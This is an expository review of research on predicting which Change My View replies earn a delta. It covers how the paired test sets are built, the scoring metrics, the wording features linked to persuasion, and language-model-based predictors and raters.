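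This is the best evidence that something other than the argument affects who wins a delta, but the effect sizes are uncertain. The result for veterans comes from 229 people and is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Manzoor and colleagues merged the seven original groups into three after looking at the results, which makes it easier to find a pattern. Only two of the original groups, those with 10 to 19 deltas and those with 100 or more, showed a significant difference on their own.

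Challengers could also affect one another. If hiding a veteran's count led an OP to give the delta to a rival whose count was still visible, the comparison would include both the veteran's loss and the rival's gain, and so exaggerate how much visibility helps any one person. The researchers assume this did not happen and list the assumption as a limitation.

They suspect that OPs use the delta count as a shortcut when an argument is tiring to read. Among users with at least 100 deltas, hiding the count hurt those who wrote the longest replies more than those who wrote the shortest, by 6.45 percentage points. They found no such pattern among users with 10 to 19 deltas. Nobody randomised reply length, so the comparison is exploratory. It agrees with Manzoor's earlier talk, in which reputation accounted for 89 percent of the combined effect of reputation and skill when replies were long and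 82 percent when they were short.

Manzoor and colleagues also looked at how OPs argued back. When a challenger's delta count was visible, OPs rebutted more of what challengers with fewer than 40 deltas had written. They rebutted less of what veterans had written, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as mistrust of people with modest records, but they did not ask the OPs. The program they used to identify rebuttals also missed more than half of them in testing.

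The experiment and the instrumental-variable study give similar results for veterans but seem to conflict for users in the middle, since ten more deltas help in the second study while showing 15 hurts in the first. However, *Influence via Ethos* estimates the effect of a higher count compared with a lower one, while the experiment compares a visible count with none. An OP might be kinder to an apparent newcomer than to someone with 15 deltas and still be more impressed by 100 than by 15. The model in Manzoor's talk also assumes that every ten deltas have the same effect, so it could not have detected a dip in the middle.

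A language model given only the post and the reply lacks the replier's delta count, which appears next to their username and can give two identical replies different chances of winning a delta. If successful users also share a recognisable writing style, the model might learn to favour that style, even though part of their success came from their delta counts.

### Position in the reply network

A challenger's position among the other participants is also associated with success. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* represents each discussion as a network, with an arrow for every reply from one user to another. It matches each challenger who won the first delta in a discussion with an unsuccessful one who had used similar vocabulary, and compares their positions in the network just before the delta was awarded.

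By that point the winners had written slightly more replies than the losers (2.14 against 2.02 on average) and received slightly fewer (1.37 against 1.52). The researchers suggest that winners first explore other people's views and then combine them into a substantial argument. The timing of the measurement could also explain some of the difference between replies written and replies received. Just before the award, the winner has normally posted a comment that the OP has yet to answer, because the answer will be the delta, while the unsuccessful challenger may already have had a response.

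This ratio still helped with prediction. The researchers scored their programs by the probability of ranking a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Their best program reached 0.648 with language features alone and 0.701 when they added the ratio. The ratio alone gave 0.614, almost as high as all the language features together. Someone who saw only the 0.701 might overestimate how well the program could predict winners from the arguments themselves.

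After the award, winners gained about 2.2 more incoming replies than their matched losers, and nearly as many when the researchers excluded replies to the winning comment. The delta may have made others want to talk to the winners. But the winners had also just been active in the discussion, while some of the losers may have left it, which could widen the gap even if the delta had no effect.

The 2023 preprint of *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* states that a user's network position "influences their persuasiveness online". The version published in 2024 replaces "influences" with "is associated with" and acknowledges that establishing causal claims would require a randomised experiment.

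## How the standard paired test is built and scored

Tan and colleagues tried to hold many of these influences constant by matching each successful line of argument with a similar unsuccessful one from the same discussion. A predictor must pick the one that won the delta. Researchers have since reused these pairs or changed how the test is built, and those changes affect what a score means.

### Finding a matching failure

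A line of argument consists of the root challenger's own replies along one branch of a discussion. Tan and colleagues start with a line that won a delta, then choose the unsuccessful line in the same discussion whose opening reply is closest in vocabulary to the winner's.

They first remove stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". They then compute the Jaccard similarity of the two opening replies,

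J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where *A* and *B* are the sets of different words in each. The top of the fraction counts the words that appear in both replies, and the bottom counts the words that appear in at least one. Suppose the winner's opening reply has 40 different content words, a losing one has 50, and they share 15. Adding 40 and 50 counts the shared words twice, so the two replies contain 40 + 50 − 15 = 75 different words between them, and the similarity is 15/75 = 0.2. If another losing reply of 50 words shared 20 with the winner, its similarity would be 20/70, or about 0.29, and it would take the first one's place.

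Tan and colleagues wanted to study how people express an argument more than what they argue, so they needed replies that make similar claims in different words. Matching replies by shared vocabulary is only a rough way to find them. The two replies about speed limits share many words but raise different objections. The procedure also takes the closest losing reply available, even if none is very close.

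Matching replies by Jaccard similarity tends to avoid pairs of very different lengths, though considerable differences remain. A reply with 40 different words and one with 200 cannot score above 40/200 = 0.2, even if the longer reply contains every word of the shorter one.

### What the filters remove

Tan and colleagues drop cases where an opening reply has fewer than 50 words, because such replies may be clarifying questions rather than arguments. They also require at least ten challengers in the discussion and at least three unsuccessful lines of argument before the OP's last reply. These two conditions are meant to ensure that the OP saw enough counterarguments, so that the unsuccessful reply in a pair is less likely to be one the OP never read.

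This protection is incomplete because the last condition applies to the discussion as a whole. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the losing reply does not have to be among the three, so a reply that arrived after the OP had left could still enter a pair if its wording was the closest to the winning reply's.

They also delete edits that users marked as such, since a line like "Edit: thanks for the delta" would reveal which reply succeeded, and they replace quotations and links with standard placeholders.

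This leaves 3,456 pairs for training and 807 held-out pairs. When Tan and colleagues tuned their programs on the training pairs, they kept all pairs from the same OP together, so a program could not score well by learning one person's tastes and then being tested on that same person. They ran the final test on the held-out pairs only once.

### Three versions of the test

A challenger may persuade the OP with the opening reply or with something written later. Tan and colleagues therefore made one version of the test that shows only the opening replies and another that shows everything each challenger wrote along the branch. A third version removes differences in length by cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

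| Version | What the predictor sees | Accuracy from word count alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root reply | The two opening replies | About 60% |
| Full path | All of each challenger's replies along the branch | About 66% |
| Root truncated | The two opening replies, cut to equal length | 50% |

Word count is a better predictor on full exchanges, where it also partly reflects the original poster's interest. On the truncated version it can do no better than chance, which confirms that truncation removed length as a cue.

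Tan and colleagues wanted to match pairs on both topic and length but did not have enough data. They matched on vocabulary because people in a pilot study found those pairs easier to compare than pairs of equal length.

If the winning reply has 180 words and the losing one 110, truncation removes the last 70 words of the winner, which may contain the point that changed the OP's mind. Tan and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into a feature that stops working after truncation, because it may only have lost the text it depended on. A feature that still works must reflect something besides length.

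This version may also fail to hide from a language model which reply was originally longer. The longer reply, cut at a fixed number of words, will usually break off mid-sentence, while the shorter one ends normally. Unlike a program that only counts words, a language model could use this clue to recover much of the advantage that truncation was supposed to remove. Cutting both replies somewhere before the end of the shorter one would avoid this.

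### What crude methods score

These figures are the baseline for judging other results, because a model that picks the right reply 60 percent of the time does no better than always picking the longer one. A bag-of-words program, which uses how often each word occurs but ignores word order, did about as well as word count, with 59.6 percent on the held-out pairs. Tan and colleagues found features that beat both, the best of them based on the overlap between a reply and the original post.

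With 807 held-out pairs, a score near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A model would need to beat the length baseline by several points before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference, unless the researchers compared the two methods pair by pair.

The longer reply still tends to win when pairs with very short or very long replies are excluded. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) reused the pairs but, to reduce length bias, kept only those where both opening replies had between 20 and 1,200 words. This removed only 45 training pairs and 7 held-out pairs, and word count still identified the winner in 59.25 percent of the remaining 800 held-out pairs.

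Entry order is a much weaker guide. Choosing the earlier reply is correct for 54.3 percent of the training pairs. Random guessing would rarely get above 52 percent on that many pairs, so some of the advantage of being early remains after matching. But the earlier reply wins only about 1.2 times as often as the later one, while the first two challengers win about three times as often as the tenth.

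That contrast exaggerates what the matching achieved, since few pairs compare a first challenger with a tenth. Tan and colleagues do not report how well entry order would do on randomly chosen pairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakening came from the vocabulary matching and the filters. Entry order also ignores clock time, and a gap of two days probably matters more than a gap of two minutes. Still, a model that could infer the order of every pair, and knew nothing else, would gain only about four points over chance, so timing alone could not get a model to 65 percent.

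Pairing does not control for several other differences, such as the challengers' delta counts and whether the OP had already read the same point elsewhere in the thread.

### How later tests differ

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *What Changed Your Mind*, and Chen and colleagues both built their own pairs from the same corpus.

| | Tan and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
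|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,263 | 12,879 | 3,016 |
| Choice of losing text | Closest opening reply | Every one above a similarity threshold | Random root reply |
| Short replies | Drop those under 50 words | Drop those of 50 words or fewer | No filter described |
| Minimum number of challengers | 10 | 10 | None described |
| Check on the OP's presence | Three failures before the OP's last reply | None described | None described |
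| Control for length | Truncated version | Equal number of turns | None described |

Zeng and colleagues paired every successful exchange in a discussion with every unsuccessful one, then dropped pairs with a Jaccard similarity below 0.5. That threshold is high, since two texts with 50 distinct words each would have to share at least 34 of them. It would be easier to reach if they kept stopwords such as "the" and "is", which they do not mention removing. They attribute the threshold to Tan and colleagues, who describe picking the closest match and set no minimum.

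Using every combination makes the dataset look larger than it is. The 12,879 pairs come from 2,396 posts, an average of more than five per post, so the same text can appear in several pairs. If a model misjudges one winning exchange, it may get all of those pairs wrong.

Successful exchanges in this dataset tended to have fewer turns than unsuccessful ones. To stop their model from relying on this difference, Zeng and colleagues dropped pairs in which the unsuccessful exchange had fewer turns, and shortened the unsuccessful exchange to match when it had more. This equalizes the number of turns but not the number of words. It also means that unsuccessful exchanges may stop at an odd point, while successful ones run to their natural end.

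Zeng and colleagues also withheld the OP's words, including the original post, from their model to concentrate on the challengers' language. But this means the model has to judge a persuasion attempt without being given the view it was aimed at.

Chen and colleagues made several opposite choices. They paired each root reply that had won a delta directly, across 2,262 posts, with a random unsuccessful root reply to the same post. This keeps the main benefit of pairing, but the losing reply may be a clarifying question, only a couple of lines long, or something the OP never read. The paired replies can also differ in length, and reply length was the strongest positive predictor of the OP's verdict among the nine features of posts and replies they examined.

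Random pairing has the advantage of keeping more of the differences in what challengers argued. Tan and colleagues deliberately played those differences down because they were interested in style, but they matter when testing whether a language model understands arguments. Close matching removes some easy giveaways, such as a losing reply that is off topic, but it also removes pairs in which one challenger had a better idea. None of these three studies combined random pairs with Tan and colleagues' filters, a combination that would keep more of the substance while excluding many replies that had no chance of persuading.

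Other researchers don't use pairs. Jo and colleagues have their program predict the outcome of every comment the OP answered, and Freeborn and colleagues cut a discussion off at a random point and ask a language model how likely the OP is to change their mind. Both methods are closer to the situation of someone taking part in a discussion, who does not know that exactly one of two replies will succeed. But without a comparison between replies to the same post, a program can improve its score just by recognising topics on which OPs often give deltas, such as food or computer games.

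### Scoring one reply at a time

When a predictor chooses between two replies, the natural score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the successful reply. When it judges replies one at a time, it can make two kinds of error, so researchers usually report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of successful replies that it labels successful, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful replies that it labels successful.

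Arnaudo and colleagues, for example, showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini a post with a single reply and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They used equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies. The model classified 37.9 percent of the successful replies and 30.6 percent of the unsuccessful ones as successful. It was therefore right about 69.4 percent of the unsuccessful replies, which made up most of its correct answers. Its overall accuracy was the average of 37.9 and 69.4 percent, or about 53.6 percent.

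Chen and colleagues also have their models judge replies one at a time, even though they collected them in pairs. Their main score is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between the model and the OPs with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* is the chance agreement. To find *c*, suppose the model says yes to a share *y* of all replies, regardless of what they contain. Half of the replies won a delta, so it would agree with the OP on ½*y* of all cases by saying yes and on ½(1 − *y*) by saying no. These add up to ½, whatever *y* is. With half the labels positive, therefore,

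κ = (*a* − ½) / ½ = 2*a* − 1.

The highest kappa that Chen and colleagues report, 0.178, corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + 0.178)/2, or 58.9 percent. This is consistent with their lowest error rate, 41.1 percent. Because guessing gives a kappa of 0 but an accuracy of 50 percent, the same result can sound worse as a kappa than as an accuracy.

On balanced data, kappa also equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For GPT-5.4 mini, that is 0.379 − 0.306, or about 0.07. A model that outputs yes for every item has a true positive rate of 1, but its kappa is zero because its false positive rate is also 1.

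### Why choosing between two replies is easier

As one would expect, GPT-5.4 mini did somewhat better when Arnaudo and colleagues showed it both replies and asked which had won. It was right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.6 percent for single replies. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used partly different replies and their margins of error overlap.

A model that judges a single reply has to estimate how good a reply must be to succeed. That depends on how firmly the OP holds the view and how readily the OP gives out deltas, which the model can only guess from the post. A model that compares two replies to the same post doesn't need this estimate, because both replies face the same OP and the better one is still more likely to have won, even if the OP is stubborn. Exactly one reply in each pair succeeded and the model has to pick it, so a general tendency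 to predict failure doesn't lower its accuracy.

Paired judgements are also more accurate for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a judge scores every reply, and the scores of winners and losers follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. With the best possible cut-off and equal numbers of winners and losers, the judge classifies a single reply correctly with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the judge sees a winner and a loser together and picks the one with the higher score, the probability of being correct is Φ(*d*/√2), which is always larger when *d* is above zero. The second reply adds information because a low score for one reply makes it more likely that the other won.

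Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 53.6 percent on single replies corresponds to about 55 percent on pairs, so the change of format could explain a good part of GPT-5.4 mini's improvement even if the model understood the arguments no better. The 58.9 percent from Chen and colleagues would likewise become roughly 62 percent. The original figure is for single replies, so it doesn't show that the model did worse than word count, which achieves 60 percent on Tan and colleagues' pairs. Even the converted figure comes from different pairs, on which word count might do better or worse.

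Zeng and colleagues also prefer comparisons because, they say, people do hardly better than chance at yes-or-no judgments of persuasiveness, but the result they cite from Tan and colleagues does not show this. In that pilot study, people compared two original posts and said which poster would be easier to persuade. They scored 50 percent, but this was on a paired task, and they were judging posts instead of replies.

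Language models sometimes favour a text because it comes first or second in the prompt, so Arnaudo and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

### When deltas are rare

Accuracy is easy to interpret on balanced data, but on the forum, a model could almost always be right by predicting that every comment will fail to persuade. The version of the corpus used for *ARGUS* has 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments, or about 1.1 percent. Deltas are more common in the test data of Jo and colleagues, where 509 of 7,356 comments earned one, but always predicting failure would still be right 93 percent of the time.

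On balanced data, a judge that recognises 70 percent of successful replies and wrongly accepts 30 percent of unsuccessful ones would have an accuracy of 70 percent and a kappa of 0.4, far above anything Chen and colleagues observed. If the same judge were given 10,000 comments with the success rate in the *ARGUS* data, about 114 of them would have won a delta. The judge would find 80 of these but also accept 2,966 comments that failed. Its accuracy would still be 70 percent, well below the 98.9 percent it would get by always saying no, and its kappa would drop to about 0.03. Fewer than 3 in 100 of the comments it accepted would have been successful. Only the mix of comments differs between the two cases, so a kappa from balanced pairs is a poor guide to how the same model would do on a live thread.

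Jo and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on how rare successes are. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score needed to predict success is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a random successful comment scores higher than a random unsuccessful one. The study of reply networks uses the same measure. Pairwise accuracy is nearly the same, except that both comments in a pair come from one discussion.

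An example from Jo and colleagues shows how the AUC differs from ordinary accuracy. An OP argued that the SAT, an American college admissions test, should not include trigonometry. A challenger who had studied mathematics replied that the test sets a bar for selective colleges and had not kept the OP out of college altogether. This comment won a delta. Another challenger pointed out that school geometry is supposed to include trigonometry, and did not win one. Their program gave the first comment a 7.3 percent chance of success and the second 3.9 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it would have predicted failure for both and been wrong about the winner. The AUC counts the pair as a success because the winning comment got the higher probability.

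The AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. If the program had given 73 and 39 percent, the ranking would have been the same. Freeborn and colleagues want usable forecasts, so they report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a delta counts as 1 and no delta as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. They also report F1, which combines the share of actual deltas that the model predicts with the share of its predicted deltas that are correct. F1 has no fixed value for guessing, and a model that predicts a delta every time scores 0.67 on balanced data.

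## Which features of an argument go with a delta

The best predictor of a delta that Tan and colleagues measured on their matched pairs was how a reply's vocabulary compares with the post's. Winning replies tend to use words about the subject that the OP had not used. Like every other pattern researchers have found in the wording of CMV replies, this is only an association, because nobody assigned challengers at random to use new words, cite sources or tell stories.

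### New subject words

Let *A* be the set of different words in a reply and *O* the set in the original post. Tan and colleagues measured the overlap in four ways:

- the number of shared words, |A ∩ O|
- the share of the reply's words that also appear in the post, |A ∩ O| / |A|
- the share of the post's words that the reply repeats, |A ∩ O| / |O|
- the Jaccard similarity of the reply and the post

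The researchers calculated four measures of word overlap between the reply and the post, each for stopwords, for content words (all other words) and for both together, which gave twelve features. The most useful was the share of the reply's content words that also appear in the post. Replies with a lower share were more likely to win a delta. Suppose an OP wants to ban cars from city centres, and two challengers each use 50 different content words. If 20 of the first reply's words also appear in the post, its share is 0.4. The second reply discusses ambulances, deliveries and wheelchair users, which the OP never mentioned, so it has only 10 words in common with the post, a share of 0.2, and would be more likely to win.

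Stopwords showed the opposite pattern, as winning replies shared more of them with the original post. People in conversation sometimes adapt their style to each other, and sharing small words such as "the" and "if" may be a sign of this. So the winning replies seemed to say something new in a style close to the original poster's.

Reply length affects these comparisons. A longer reply repeats more of the post's words, but those words tend to make up a smaller share of the reply because the post has only so many to repeat. When the researchers cut both replies to the same length, winning replies still used fewer of the post's content words, but they now shared fewer of its stopwords too. The finding about new subject words is therefore more robust than the one about matching style.

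Tan and colleagues gave the overlap features to a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It picked the winner in 65.1 percent of the 807 held-out pairs, about 44 more pairs than the bag-of-words program, which was right 59.6 percent of the time. On the truncated replies, where word count is no help, it was still right about 64 percent of the time. Adding features of style and individual words hardly improved its accuracy.

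New words may indicate new information or a different way of looking at the question, but the program cannot measure whether the new material is any good. The researchers also tried methods that come closer to measuring meaning, including word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance in meaning between reply and post predicted success, but adding it to the simpler features did not improve the predictions.

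### Links, calm words and hedges

Tan and colleagues also looked for patterns in the replies alone, and corrected for the number of features they tested. Equalising length removed or reversed some of these patterns:

| Feature of the opening reply | Winners, compared with losers | After cutting both to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Links | More | Still more |
| Emotional intensity of the words | Lower | Still lower |
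| Share of definite articles ("the") | Higher | Still higher |
| Hedges, such as "it could be the case" | More | No clear difference |
| Positive words | More | Fewer |

On CMV, replies that linked to outside sources were more likely to earn a delta, although some psychologists have reported a backfire effect, in which contrary evidence strengthens people's beliefs. The sources may have persuaded the OP, but challengers who look for sources may also argue more carefully in other ways.

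Replies that earned a delta used calmer words, especially at the beginning. The researchers measured emotional intensity by averaging ratings of how calm or exciting each word in a reply is. "Librarian" is near the calm end of the scale and "terrorism" is near the exciting end.

The evidence linking hedging to a delta is less convincing. Hedging could make an argument look weak or make it easier to accept. Arguments that won a delta contained more hedges, but they were also longer, and hedges as a share of all words did not differ significantly, so length alone could explain the result.

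### Can the post reveal whether its author will yield?

Some OPs may be hard to persuade whatever anyone writes. Tan and colleagues tested whether this shows in how OPs state their view by trying to predict from the post alone whether the OP would award any delta. They used 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 for testing. Every post had a reply from the OP and at least ten challengers, so that a post would not count as resistant merely because few people had argued with it. They also removed posts containing the word "changed", in case the OP had edited the post to add the outcome.

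The program reached an AUC of only 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The people who compared posts in the pilot study did no better than chance.

A few weak patterns appeared in how OPs wrote. Those who later changed their minds used "I" more often and "we" less often, and wrote in calmer language and more paragraphs. They also used "help" and "please" more, and words such as "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" less. Tan and colleagues connect the use of "I" with experiments in which people who had affirmed their sense of self became more open to evidence. But they also mention earlier research in which more open people used "I" less, so the psychological explanation is far from settled.

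The low score matters more for predicting deltas than the individual words do. A post seems to contain very little evidence of how readily its author changes their mind, at least that 2016 methods or a handful of human readers could detect.

### Looking for weak points in the post

Counting the words a comment shares with a post treats every part of the post alike, although some parts matter more to the OP than others. Before general-purpose language models could predict deltas from a prompt, researchers trained models specifically for the task. In 2018, Jo and colleagues built a neural network that finds the sentences in a post most open to attack and models how a comment engages with them.

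The network first turns each sentence of the post and the comment into a list of numbers. It then gives every sentence *i* of the post a vulnerability score *g*ᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*g*ⱼ).

If a post has three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their vulnerability weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then compares each sentence of the post with each sentence of the comment. In the best version, each comparison produces three numbers, which might capture relations such as disagreement or a change of subject. For each sentence of the post, the network keeps the highest value of each number across the comment, because a good objection only has to appear once. It combines these values using the vulnerability weights to predict the probability of a delta.

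Nobody told the network which sentences were vulnerable. It had to work this out from which comments won deltas.

The best version of the network reached an AUC of 0.720 on comments that the OP had answered. A logistic regression that used only the comment's words and short phrases reached 0.709, a small but statistically significant difference. When the researchers removed the vulnerability weights, the network's score fell to 0.695, below the logistic regression's. On topics absent from the training data, the network scored 0.694 and the logistic regression 0.696, so what the network had learned about weak points did not carry over.

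To check whether the weights were meaningful, Jo and colleagues took 30 posts, each with one successful and one unsuccessful comment. They asked an English speaker, who did not know which comments had succeeded, to mark the two sentences of the post that each comment mainly addressed. The sentences that successful comments addressed had higher weights on average. In a post about trigonometry in the SAT, for instance, the network gave more weight to sentences about college and the sections of the test than to those about algebra and geometry. The winning comment discussed what the test is for, and the losing one discussed geometry.

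This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from 30 posts and one annotator. The three interaction numbers were harder to interpret. Among the sentence pairs with the highest values, about 22 percent in one dimension involved a question to the OP, and 23 percent in one dimension suggested that the OP had missed something.

The simpler program's weights are easier to interpret. They linked success with the word "can" and with challengers writing about themselves ("I", "me"), and failure with "should", "no" and challengers writing about the OP ("you are"). They also linked questions to the OP with failure, perhaps because many of these questions only ask for clarification.

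### Following influence through a thread

Jo and colleagues acknowledge that their network assesses one comment without the conversation around it. Guo and colleagues tried to include that conversation, so that a model could detect when earlier comments had prepared the OP for a later one. They believe this happened when Alice changed her mind about random encounters.

They used a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores a whole sequence of labels at once. Let *x* be the comments in order, and let *y*ₜ be 1 if comment *t* wins a delta and 0 if it does not. Then

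P(*y* | *x*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ₜ exp[ Σₖ λₖ *f*ₖ(*y*ₜ, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) ].

Each *f*ₖ is a feature, each λₖ is its learned weight, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to one. Because the formula includes *y*ₜ₋₁, the label of one comment can affect the label of the next. The features describe the comment's wording, its place in the thread, its author's record and its relation to other comments, including how warmly the OP answered a similar comment earlier.

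In the best version, the researchers split each thread into rounds, with a new round starting whenever the OP wrote something. It had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for a logistic regression that treated comments separately. Its average precision, which is higher when the few winners rank near the top, was 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the regression and 0.02 for random guessing.

These figures are well above Jo and colleagues' 0.72, but much of the difference comes from the choice of comments. When Guo and colleagues kept only comments that the OP had answered, as Jo and colleagues had done, their model's AUC was 0.73. Many comments in a full thread are easy to rule out. Some are the OP's own replies, which cannot earn a delta, and the model's input shows who wrote each comment.

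The learned weights also suggest that much of the model's predictive power came from timing. A comment's place in the order had a weight of −0.674, while the next largest in magnitude, for links, was 0.117. Features of wording alone gave an AUC of 0.73, and features of the thread and its participants gave 0.84. The weights for similarity to the original post and to the OP's latest reply were both negative, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding about new words.

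It is doubtful that the model captured accumulating influence. When it processed whole threads without splitting them into rounds, its AUC was 0.87, only 0.01 above the logistic regression. Another version linked comments that were far apart but similar, such as Bob's remark about what players like and Ella's later one. These links should have helped if early comments make later ones more persuasive, but the AUC fell to 0.70. Guo and colleagues suggest that their fixed rules for drawing the links were too crude.

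They also asked 46 computer science students to explain their ratings of comments that the model had misjudged. Students who found a comment persuasive when it had won no delta often said it was because the comment attacked the OP's logic. This fits Jo and colleagues' impression that correcting an OP's reasoning often fails. But the students saw only the model's mistakes, so their answers do not show how often such attacks fail on the forum as a whole.

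### Letting language models name the features

In all of these studies, people had to either decide in advance what to measure or use a network that is hard to interpret. In an October 2026 study, Arnaudo and colleagues instead had a language model propose the features.

The researchers took 150 of Tan and colleagues' training pairs and had GPT-5.4 mini compare the 300 replies two at a time, each shown with its post. In each of 6,000 comparisons, the model was asked to describe in its own words how the replies differed in ways that might matter for persuasion, and to identify which showed more of each quality. The two replies were always to different posts, and the model did not have to choose a winner. It listed about 7.7 differences per comparison, in more than 17,000 different phrasings overall. A larger model grouped the common ones into 45 features. The researchers then removed two leftover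 categories and the features that described the post, which left 29 features of replies.

A statistical choice model then turned the scattered remarks into scores. Let Δ be the difference between two replies on some feature, such as their use of evidence. The chance that the language model mentions the feature at all is

σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and γ reflects how readily the model brings up that feature. The larger the difference, in either direction, the likelier a mention. If the model does mention the feature, the chance that it rates the first reply higher is σ(Δ + β), where β corrects for any tendency to favour whichever text comes first.

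Suppose γ is −3 and β is 0. If two replies are equal in their use of evidence, the language model will mention evidence about 9 percent of the time. If they differ by 2, it will mention evidence about 27 percent of the time. When it does, it will correctly name the stronger reply 88 percent of the time. If the model doesn't mention a feature, this therefore suggests that the replies don't differ much in it.

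Some scores were too noisy to trust, so the researchers kept a feature only if the comparisons gave precise enough scores for it and at least three quarters of the variation in those scores reflected real differences between replies. Sixteen of the 29 features met both conditions.

To test the features, Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rate replies on each one from 0 to 10 and trained a logistic regression on 400 of Tan and colleagues' pairs. On 800 held-out pairs, the regression picked the winning reply 62.6 percent of the time with all 29 features and 62.1 percent with the 16 reliable ones. Tan and colleagues' hand-made features, trained on the same 400 pairs, got 63.75 percent, and word count alone got 59.25 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the ranking is uncertain. When asked directly which reply had won, GPT-5.4 mini was right 56.9 percent of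 the time, so its ratings were more useful as inputs to the regression than its direct answers were.

The elaborate search may not have added much. The researchers also asked a language model to list 16 qualities of persuasive replies without showing it any discussions, and that list reached 61.25 percent. The main advantage of the discovered features is that they overlap less, which makes them more useful for describing winning replies.

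The next table gives the share of held-out pairs in which the winning reply had the higher rating. Chance is 50 percent.

| Quality of the reply | Winner rated higher | Clearly different from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete illustration | 60.4% | Yes |
| Qualified rebuttal, which narrows the claim or notes exceptions | 59.6% | Yes |
| Counterexamples | 58.1% | Yes |
| Outside evidence or expert authority | 57.5% | Yes |
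| Granting part of the OP's point first | 53.2% | No |
| Emotional appeal | 51.6% | No |
| Firsthand experience | 49.7% | No |
| Pointed questions | 49.4% | No |
| Confrontational tone | 48.5% | No |

Examples and evidence were better than tone at distinguishing arguments that earned a delta from those that didn't. This fits the earlier result for links. A hostile tone did slightly worse than chance, but the difference is too small to be sure of. Judging by the figure for qualified rebuttals, limiting a claim may matter more than adding words like "perhaps".

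Length could explain much of this contrast. Arnaudo and colleagues did not match the two replies in a pair for length, and the longer one tended to win. A longer reply has more room for examples, exceptions and sources, but it isn't necessarily angrier or more emotional. All 19 features that clearly differed from chance were more common in winning replies, which would be expected if many of them partly measured length. Rating truncated replies, or comparing only pairs of similar length, would show how much of the advantage of evidence remains after accounting for length.

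### A result of 82 percent

Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*. They took eight qualities from psychological experiments in which people rated written messages and reported how much each had changed their belief. The qualities included how interesting a message would be if it were true, how likely people would be to share it, and how truthful it seemed. Three language models then rated replies from Tan and colleagues' pairs on each quality from 1 to 5.

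The researchers gave these ratings to a random forest, a program that combined the votes of 300 decision trees. They added an estimate of belief change calculated from the experiments. The forest classified about 82 percent of replies correctly with ratings from Google's Gemma 2, and about 73 percent with ratings from Llama 3 or Mixtral. The models did worse when asked directly which reply was more persuasive. Gemma 2 was right 56.9 percent of the time, Llama 3 64.9 percent and Mixtral 61.7 percent.

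The most useful ratings included "interesting if true", "influential", "shareable" and the ability to hold attention. Truthfulness was among the least useful. Hoang and colleagues note that this may be because replies on CMV do not vary much in accuracy, so it does not show that OPs are indifferent to truth. The "influential" rating was named "persuasive" in the prompt, so it was in effect the language model's own judgment of whether the argument was persuasive.

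The 82 percent may be too high. Arnaudo and colleagues also combined a language model's ratings with a trained classifier, used more features and a newer model, and reached about 62 percent on nearly the same held-out pairs. One difference is that their model rated each reply separately, while Hoang and colleagues showed theirs the winner and the loser together, as "comment1" and "comment2", and do not report shuffling the order. If the winner usually came first and the model tended to rate the first comment differently, the classifier could pick the winner from the ratings regardless of the comments' content. The published description does not establish that this happened, but repeating the ratings with the order shuffled would settle it. Nobody compared the ratings with human ones either, so it is unclear whether the model's ratings for "shareable" match what a human reader would mean by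 the word.

### Do stories persuade?

One OP thought "be yourself" was useless advice. A challenger described trying to act like the person each date wanted, until parents, friends and finally one of the dates gave the same advice and it sank in. The OP awarded a delta and mentioned the example. *ARGUS* uses this case to introduce the question of whether such stories generally help.

Earlier research suggested that stories make little difference. Antoniak and colleagues trained a program to find stories in Reddit posts and saw no strong link with deltas. Nabhani and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2025 after a large-scale analysis of the forum. *ARGUS*, which Nabhani and three co-authors published in 2026, reports that stories do make a difference.

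For *ARGUS*, seven students labelled 620 posts and comments as stories or not. They then split into two groups, and each group rated three narrative qualities from 1 to 5. The students often disagreed about what counts as a story, so the researchers treated it as a matter of degree. A comment that four of the seven called a story counted as more of a story than one that only two did. The researchers trained small language models to reproduce these judgements and applied them across the corpus.

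Comments that scored one standard deviation higher as stories had 57 percent higher odds of a delta, after adjustment for length, commenter and OP. That would raise a 1.1 percent chance to about 1.7 percent. The strongest single quality was curiosity, or how much a comment leaves the reader wanting to know what happened. Each standard deviation of curiosity went with 82 percent higher odds, compared with 3 percent for having clear characters. Curiosity resembles the "interesting if true" rating that Hoang and colleagues found useful, but both studies used a program to estimate the quality and did not ask the OPs whether they had felt it.

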